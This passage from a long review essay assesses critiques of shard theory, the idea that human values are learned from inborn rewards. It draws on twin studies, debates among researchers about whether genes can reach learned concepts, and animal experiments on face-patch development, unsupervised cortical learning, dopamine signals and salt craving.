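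Twin studies are also poor at detecting the effect of culture. Researchers usually do them within one society, and a custom that everybody shares contributes nothing to the differences between people. The small effect of the shared family environment therefore does not mean that culture has little influence on values.

Miller accused critics of heritability of repeating old misconceptions. He has a good case on one point, since high heritability together with a weak family effect is strong evidence against the idea that parents instil most of the differences in their children's values. But shard theory does not depend on that idea, and the figures do not show whether a gene alters an inborn reward, alters the speed of learning or helps to build a circuit for one particular value.

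The figures are also uncertain, because twin studies of behavioural traits tend to give higher estimates than methods that start from measured DNA. Geneticists disagree about how much of the gap comes from rare variants that the DNA methods miss, and how much from twin researchers' assumption that identical twins' environments are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. Miller acknowledged in 2022 that there were not yet very good DNA-based studies of political, religious and moral values. A lower estimate would weaken his critique a little, but it would not help confirm shard theory, which predicts no particular number.

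Miller's deeper complaint is that the word "learned" discourages people from asking what a trait is for. Lungs need oxygen to grow properly, but nobody would say they learn their structure from the air. Genes that build brains can likewise rely on constant features of a child's world, such as solid objects, gravity and other people. A mind might therefore contain many specialised adaptations, each with its own evolutionary purpose, even if all of them needed experience to develop. Much of this is compatible with shard theory. The remaining disagreement is over how many specialised drives there are, which heritability does not settle.

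### Ways for genes to reach a learned concept

Other critics disputed Turner's argument that learned concepts are inaccessible to genes because their locations in the brain are unpredictable. The AI researcher Leo Gao replied that examples can identify a concept without specifying its location. In Gao's deliberately crude illustration, the genome stores a few compressed pictures of trees. Once the brain has matured, some process shows it the pictures and finds the neuron that responds most strongly, wherever it is.

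Gao thought that even death could be identified in this way. Death follows severe illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. Death is probably the concept that best fits these conditions, even for someone who believes in ghosts. People from very different cultures agree that the dead have much less influence on the world than the living.

Pope doubted that this would work for any concept that is even moderately abstract. Ideas of death vary a great deal, and adults often have to explain to children that a dead person has not just gone far away. If the fear were inborn, he would expect children to acquire it as soon as they grasped the concept. He also saw no need for an inborn fear, since death is plainly bad for nearly everything else a person cares about. As an example of an aversion that evolution did not prepare him for, Pope said he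 would hate to have his arm turned into a balloon animal.

Gao conceded that the fear of death could derive from other fears, but thought that some of those were also abstract and might be anchored by examples. Turner replied that the concepts in Gao's description of death, such as unconsciousness, are themselves learned and equally hard to find. He compared the proposal to ideas for aligning AI that sound workable until somebody tries them. Like Turner, Gao expected genes to hard-wire only a few things, so they disagreed less than it first seemed. Gao mainly argued that hard-wiring a concept is possible, and did not describe the circuit that would store the examples and run the search.

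Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed a mechanism with better support from biology. Unlike Miller, he argued in a 2015 essay that people learn nearly all important mental skills, and he told Miller that the evidence for a mostly random cortex was overwhelming. But he thinks evolution solved the problem of inaccessibility many times through a mechanism he calls proxy matching. A simple inborn circuit responds to something that usually accompanies the target. During a critical period, its responses train a learned circuit, which then takes over.

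Imprinting in chicks is his clearest case. The inborn circuit detects something like a large moving object that stays nearby, which is normally almost always a parent. The chick learns what this object looks like and later follows only its real parents or a very good imitation. If a human or a glider is there during the critical period, the chick may attach to that instead. One would expect such mistakes if genes supplied a rough detector and no concept of a parent.

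Cannell extended the idea to romantic jealousy, which Pope and Turner had been unable to explain. In this account, inborn cues such as body shape first help fix attraction on a particular person. Other inborn circuits respond to signs of interest, such as eye contact, smiles and touching. Together, these can roughly detect when the desired person is showing interest in somebody else, which is the situation that provokes jealousy. This account is far more speculative than the one for chicks, but it shows how a few crude detectors could combine to represent a fairly abstract idea.

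Turner answered that Cannell had not shown that genes reliably locate learned concepts. Imprinting starts from things the animal can see, and Turner had always allowed genes to hard-wire responses to those. Cannell replied that his proposal was meant precisely to explain how genes locate concepts, and that the method only has to be reliable in a fairly normal childhood. Pope accepted that imprinting can work through simple circuits and expected engineers to be able to guide an AI's values by similar indirect means.

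Jan Kulveit, who co-founded a group that studies complex systems made up of humans and AIs, points out in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024) that living things pursued goals long before any of them had a cortex. A single cell can grow into an elephant with all its organs in place, and organisms without neurons find food and avoid danger. The genome therefore already contained elaborate control systems when the cortex evolved, and only had to connect the new learning machinery to them. Kulveit thinks the main connection is interoception, the sense of the body's internal state.

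His account draws on active inference, a theory in which the brain predicts its inputs and acts to make the predictions come true. Suppose genes permanently fix one prediction at "not hungry". Older bodily systems determine what hunger is. The brain can fulfil the prediction only by getting food, so it learns what food looks like, where to find it and how to plan a meal. Fear works in a similar way. When a person merely thinks of a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon, the old chemistry of fear starts to activate. The brain has learned that such thoughts go with that bodily state, and it plans ways to avoid the state.

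Kulveit later wrote that Turner's essay had confused many people by overlooking all this. Turner agreed that the control circuitry came first and that the essay would have been stronger if it had discussed this. He also accepted that the genome might have more access to learned concepts than he had supposed. For instance, an ancestor with a much simpler picture of the world might have evolved a food detector that its descendants inherited. But he asked what evidence there was that genes have meaningful access to abstract concepts, and he could not see how bodily signals would make love of one's family easier to specify.

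Kulveit's example does not supply that evidence, because it shows that a thought can set off a bodily reaction but not how much of the link was inborn. Byrnes's thought assessors would also explain such a reaction. However, Kulveit's proposal changes what counts as a simple reward circuit. A circuit that responds to one bodily signal may look simple but depend on a lot of older machinery that computes the signal.

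### How much depends on the word "direct"

Kulveit said it was unclear whether his mechanism should count as direct or indirect. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, built an objection on this, arguing that if human brains reliably arrive at a certain algorithm, then for practical purposes the genome specifies it. Turner disagreed, pointing again to the edge detectors that nearly everyone's visual cortex learns. He would call the sunk cost fallacy directly specified only if genes specified a circuit that would eventually fire in sunk-cost situations and influence the decision.

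Kosoy answered that "directly specified" has no definite meaning until somebody states how the genes encode the result. She suggested replacing it with quantities that one could in principle measure. Let *g* be a person's genome and *e* their environment. Together they produce a brain, *b* = *f*(*g*, *e*), and the brain has some property, *h*(*b*), such as how much the person cares about status. One can then ask whether *h*(*b*) shares more information with *g* or with *e*, and whether it is easier to change by altering *g* or *e*.

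These questions are clearer, but both concern how much influence genes have, while Turner and Pope want to know how that influence works, since engineers might copy the mechanism. The first question also has the same weakness as heritability, because differences between genomes carry no information about a property that every human genome produces equally well.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about wording. Turner, Cannell and Kulveit could all agree that a rough inborn signal trains a learned response, and still disagree about whether the genome has "accessed" the concept. Turner's estimates changed partly because of this ambiguity. Richard Ngo, who persuaded him to raise his estimate to 8 per cent, had complained that what one person calls "roundabout methods" another might call direct specification.

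The later drop to 3 per cent had a more factual basis, though a narrow one. Turner had read about a 1950s critique by the psychologist Daniel Lehrman. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, had described the pecking of newly hatched chicks as innate, but Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. This is a good reason to look for a developmental history behind any supposed instinct, but it is little evidence about whether human genes can reach an abstract concept. The movements in the egg may also depend heavily on genes.

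The two sides also disagree about what a baby's brain contains, which a perfect definition would not settle. Kosoy suspects that people are born with a coarse model of the world that already contains concepts such as "other humans", which learning then refines. If so, reward could refer to those concepts from the beginning. Under shard theory, the newborn cortex has no such model.

A reader of Turner's essay described two ways an inborn detector might work in imprinting. It might label the learned concept, so that the brain's later decisions refer to "parent" as such, or it might only trigger reward, leaving ordinary reinforcement to build habits around whatever the animal has learned to recognise. The first would give genes more control over what the animal ends up caring about, while the second is close to the juice example. The reader expected both to occur.

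Another reader proposed a genetic test. If a gene changed how its carriers thought about seeking power and had no other visible effect, that would show fine genetic control over an abstract concept, even if the gene acted indirectly. The reader acknowledged that it would be hard in practice to establish that the gene affected nothing else. Pope replied that how the gene produced this effect would still matter to anyone hoping to imitate it.

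## What experiments show about the disputed assumptions

Twin studies cannot distinguish an inborn circuit from a habit that inborn rewards helped to form. Animal experiments can do this better, because an experimenter can control what an animal sees from birth, withhold reward or change the state of its body. Nobody designed these experiments to test shard theory, and most involve mice, rats or monkeys, so they are more relevant to the assumptions about the brain than to human values.

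### Does the cortex start out random?

If the cortex learns from scratch, areas that specialise in faces should appear only after an animal has seen faces. Kosoy suspects that people are born with a coarse model of the world that already includes other people, in which case some of this specialisation should appear even without that experience.

In adult monkeys and humans, some patches of the visual cortex respond much more to faces than to other objects. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) describe in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* how they raised macaques from birth without letting them see a face. The infants' caretakers wore masks but left their hands and bodies visible, and dividers hid the other monkeys in the room. After a year, brain scans showed no face patches, although areas for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in the usual places. These monkeys preferred looking at hands,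 whereas normally raised monkeys preferred faces. Even after the face-deprived monkeys began seeing faces, their face areas never became as strong as normal.

Face patches also take time to appear in monkeys that see faces every day. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports on four normally raised infants, two of which were scanned often from the age of ten days to more than two years. According to Arcaro and Livingstone, macaques first show patches selective for still pictures of faces at about 200 days of age.

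Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that saw no faces in their first months but still preferred them, whether monkey or human. Experience then narrowed the preference to the kind of face they saw most. The initial preference must be inborn, but it need not come from the cortex. Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. A brainstem circuit could therefore turn a newborn's eyes towards faces, and Pope accepts that such circuits exist.

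Byrnes also warns that experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music can also make newborns stick out their tongues. By three months, a baby has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.

The newborn cortex already has considerable structure. Arcaro and Livingstone report that newborn macaques have orderly maps of the visual field throughout the visual cortex. The parts that represent the centre of view respond more to small, curved shapes, and those that represent the edges respond more to large, straight ones. They think this is why face areas develop in the same place in every animal. Young monkeys that learned to recognise human symbols also developed areas for those symbols in consistent places. So did children who played a lot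 of Pokémon, which evolution cannot have prepared them for. Researchers have also redirected signals from the eyes into the auditory pathway, most famously in ferrets. The auditory cortex then processes visual input, but in a way that fits its existing organisation. These findings are consistent with genes fixing the cortex's layout and learning supplying its content.

This evidence supports Turner's inaccessibility argument less well. His example of people born blind assumed that their brains are laid out very differently. But Arcaro and Livingstone report that the maps of visual space persist in people born blind, and that parts of their temporal lobes respond selectively to categories such as faces through other senses. Genes might therefore be able to encode roughly where a concept will end up. However, a single face patch contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a rough location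 is far from enough to identify the ones that represent a particular idea.

Brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, have no senses to learn from. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues recorded activity in human and mouse organoids, slices of newborn mouse cortex, and flat cultures of separated mouse neurons. The organoids produced bursts of activity lasting a few hundred milliseconds. Across eight organoids, an average of 28 per cent of the recorded neurons fired at least twice in every burst, and these neurons fired in a consistent order. The flat cultures, which lack the normal organisation of brain tissue, produced no such sequences.

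The preprint attributed the sequences to an "innate preconfigured architecture", but van der Molen and colleagues dropped the word "innate" from the published abstract. UC Santa Cruz's press release, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), called them instructions "for understanding the world", which is far more than the data support. The recordings show that brain tissue can wire itself in a non-random way without experience, which counts against a strict reading of local randomness. They don't show that the sequences represent anything or would help an animal to act, so they don't contradict Byrnes's claim, which is only that the cortex is useless at first. A stable order within each organoid also doesn't show that genes dictate the same order in every brain.

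Byrnes used the small size of the genome to argue for random wiring in the cerebellum. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, make the same comparison for the cortex. The human genome holds roughly 10<sup>9</sup> bits, while a list of the cortex's connections would need at least 10<sup>15</sup>. But a genome can contain wiring rules instead of a list, and they asked how much skill such rules could encode.

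They gave each neuron in an artificial network a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that guide real neurons to one another. A much smaller "genomic" network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates how strong the connection between them should be. To find good rules, the team trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting connections, used its output as the large network's next starting point, and repeated the cycle. The aim was to minimise

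*J* = *E*<sub>0</sub>(*G*) + *γH*(*G*),

where *G* is the genomic network, *E*<sub>0</sub> is the large network's error before any training of its own, *H* is the amount of information in the genomic network, and *γ* sets how heavily that information counts.

The large network for recognising handwritten digits had about 600,000 connections, and the genomic network had about 2,000 adjustable numbers, a 322-fold compression. The large network was 94 per cent accurate as soon as the genomic network had built it, compared with 98 per cent after ordinary training and 10 per cent by chance. When the team shuffled the connections, accuracy fell to chance. On a harder set of colour photographs, a network built with 92-fold compression was 76 per cent accurate, compared with 89 per cent for a fully trained network.

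The small size of the genome is therefore a weaker argument that the cortex is useless at birth than it seems. But the model shows only that compact rules can encode a skill, not that human genes contain such rules for the cortex. Some skills may also be harder to compress than others. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that matching a signal to an earlier one requires connections that are harder to compress than those needed for telling odd from even. The model also doesn't solve Turner's problem, because it installs a skill at locations fixed in advance and never has to find a concept that the network has learned.

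### Does the brain learn without reward?

Pope, Turner and Byrnes expect mere exposure to change the cortex, because they think the brain builds its world model by predicting its inputs. Neuroscientists have usually attributed such changes to training on a task, since the changes tend to accompany better performance.

*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista and colleagues, 2025) compared the two explanations. Mice ran through virtual corridors whose walls showed textures taken from photographs, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in another. One group received water in one of the corridors and learned within about two weeks to lick there before the water came. Another group ran through the same corridors for similar periods without water. A control group saw only striped patterns.

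The team recorded between about 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at a time. For each neuron they calculated how well its activity distinguished the corridors:

*d*′ = (*μ*<sub>1</sub> − *μ*<sub>2</sub>) / ½(*σ*<sub>1</sub> + *σ*<sub>2</sub>),

where *μ*<sub>1</sub> and *μ*<sub>2</sub> are its average activity in the two corridors and *σ*<sub>1</sub> and *σ*<sub>2</sub> are the standard deviations. They counted a neuron as selective if *d*′ was at least 0.3 in either direction.

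After training, the number of selective neurons had risen sharply in visual areas towards the middle of the brain. The rise was similar in four rewarded mice and nine unrewarded ones, but did not occur in mice that had seen stripes. The unrewarded mice's brains also came to distinguish two sections of the same leaf photograph, although nothing the mice wanted depended on the difference. In the rewarded mice only, neurons in visual areas nearer the front became active in expectation of water and went quiet when it arrived.

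In a further experiment, 11 mice spent ten days running past the textures without reward, seven ran past stripes, and five had no such preparation. All then trained for five days with water as a reward. Only the mice that already knew the textures told the corridors apart on the first day they had to lick for the water. By the fifth day, all three groups were doing well.

The groups were small, but the results closely match the juice story, in which learning about objects needs no reward. They give less support to the claim that the brain learns specifically by prediction, because an unsupervised algorithm can also compress its inputs or pick out common features. Zhong and colleagues leave the comparison with self-supervised learning to future work. The mice were at least two months old, so the experiment provides little evidence about the newborn cortex. There is no sign that the unrewarded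 mice came to want leaves or circles, and shard theory still relies on reward to explain why people want things.

### Does reward do the teaching?

Foster's evidence for reinforcement learning was that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting reward. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* sets out the standard account, in which these errors adjust the value of the cue that came before the reward. If dopamine does nothing else, it should follow reward and strengthen only what leads to reward.

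Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum that hardly responded to reward. They taught mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. Dopamine in the tail rose when the mouse moved towards the side of its body opposite the recording site, whereas dopamine in the front of the striatum responded strongly to the reward.

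The team concluded that the tail receives an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the brain expected that action. The signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go after each sound, and grew again when they made a familiar movement after an unfamiliar noise. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not change it significantly. When the team triggered dopamine release in the tail at the moment of choice, the mice gradually became more likely to repeat that choice after similar sounds. The mice neither sought out nor avoided places where they received the stimulation, so the stimulation was probably neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

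The team excluded eight mice whose recordings showed a response to reward, reasoning that the probe had probably missed the tail. They checked the probe's position by imaging in six of the eight. Excluding these mice makes the recordings slightly weaker evidence that the signal doesn't respond to reward. The stimulation results don't depend on the exclusions, and nine mice without the dopamine supply to the tail learned more slowly than five controls and reached a lower peak.

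Repetition cannot replace reward, however. In a computer model, a system that learned only from action prediction errors never mastered the task, because it began by choosing at random and kept repeating those choices. A system that learned from reward succeeded, and one that used both signals learned faster. The results in mice fit this pattern. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but disrupted choices more and more once the mice were right more than about 65 per cent of the time.

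Shard theory would need only a modest change to accommodate this. Reward starts a habit, and repetition then helps stabilize it, so what people come to value may depend partly on what they have often done. But Greenstreet and colleagues studied a learned link between a sound and a movement, which is much simpler than a value such as attachment to a friend.

Dopamine may also take part in learning that has nothing to do with reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from rats as they learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either cue was linked to reward. Dopamine in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues, and later errors in predicting reward. The brain does learn from reward, but a prediction error in dopamine doesn't by itself show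 that it is doing so.

Beren Millidge, who works on machine learning and neuroscience, gives reward a smaller role in human values. Millidge agrees that it builds shard-like habits around food and other basic needs. But people in rich countries meet those needs easily, and they tend to make their many remaining choices based on their world model's concept of what a person *should* do, learned mostly from language and the surrounding culture. The cortex also sends signals to the areas that release dopamine, so a concept such as honesty could begin to produce reward itself. Millidge uses this to explain why people hold logically unrelated political opinions together. Repeatedly hearing two ideas together moves them closer in the brain's learned representation, and approval of one spreads to the other.

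Millidge calls the account speculative and expects much of it to be wrong. Experiments on mice can hardly test a theory about language. But the account addresses culture and imitation, which Pope and Turner had put off. Zhong's experiments on mice at least show that concepts can form before they are linked to reward.

In a 2024 essay, a recent graduate in cognitive science argued that shard theory neglects top-down influences. The graduate thought the theory was right about very basic reinforcement learners, but wondered whether larger, longer-running systems develop higher-level goals that direct the rest. A reader added that complex reasoning passes through consciousness, so a shard could not carry it out in secret. The graduate agreed, except possibly for people in denial. Pope and Turner do include a planner, but its choices only combine what the shards bid for. The objection is strongest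 where people deliberately overrule a habit, and none of these animal experiments examined that.

### Can the body change what a cue is worth?

If only reward and prediction shape behaviour, a cue that has always come before something disgusting should stay unattractive until the animal has a better experience with it. If inborn circuits can respond to learned predictions, as Byrnes thinks, a change in the body could make the cue attractive immediately.

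In an experiment published in 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge used rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device squirted extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to dislike the lever, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that made them crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it, jumped on it and gnawed it, although no salt came with it and intense salt had always tasted disgusting to them.

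In *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*, Byrnes attributes the experiment's result to a thought assessor that had learned to predict salt from the lever. In his account, the injections did not change this prediction, only the Steering Subsystem's response to it.

Byrnes contrasts this with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already drunk sugar-water while thirsty favoured the lever. So inborn circuits made the salt cue attractive without relevant experience, but not the sugar-water lever.

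Byrnes suspects the difference is largely due to timing. The salt arrived as soon as the lever went back into the wall, whereas a thirsty rat had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that predictions of specific bodily events fade within seconds or after a few intervening steps, while a general sense that a plan is good can last through much longer delays and more steps. This fits an earlier result, in which rats that had learned to press a food lever while hungry kept pressing it when full but seldom opened the flap. Dickinson had a similar experience in Sicily, where he ate watermelon and later threw up from too much wine. The next morning he happily set off to find more watermelon, and felt sick only when he got close to the stalls.

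*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* offers a related explanation, in which the body's current state adjusts a cue's learned value when the cue appears. The model also covers amphetamine, which stimulates dopamine and can change how attractive a cue for sugar is. Dopamine's role in salt appetite is less clear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons respond to the taste of salt according to how much the animal needs it, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, did not reduce the animals' appetite for salt. That result concerns salt itself, though, and the response to a learned cue might depend more on dopamine.

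In the online discussion of shard theory, a reader raised the salt-starved rats and the way hormones lead new mothers to care for their young at once. The reply was that a version of the theory with only reinforcement and self-supervised learning "loses points" on both. Theories with more hard-wiring predict both behaviors better. Pope's later idea of a learned pointer fixes this weakness for the salt case.

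The experiment doesn't challenge the assumption that the cortex starts out random, because the rats had to learn what the lever meant. It does show that inborn circuits can act on a learned association without locating it in the cortex. But the association was with salt, a taste that genes can recognise, and the circuits anticipated it by only a few seconds. If Byrnes is right about the timing, this mechanism alone cannot sustain a lasting concern for someone far away, and such concern would depend mostly on the more general sense of good and bad that the brain learns from experience.
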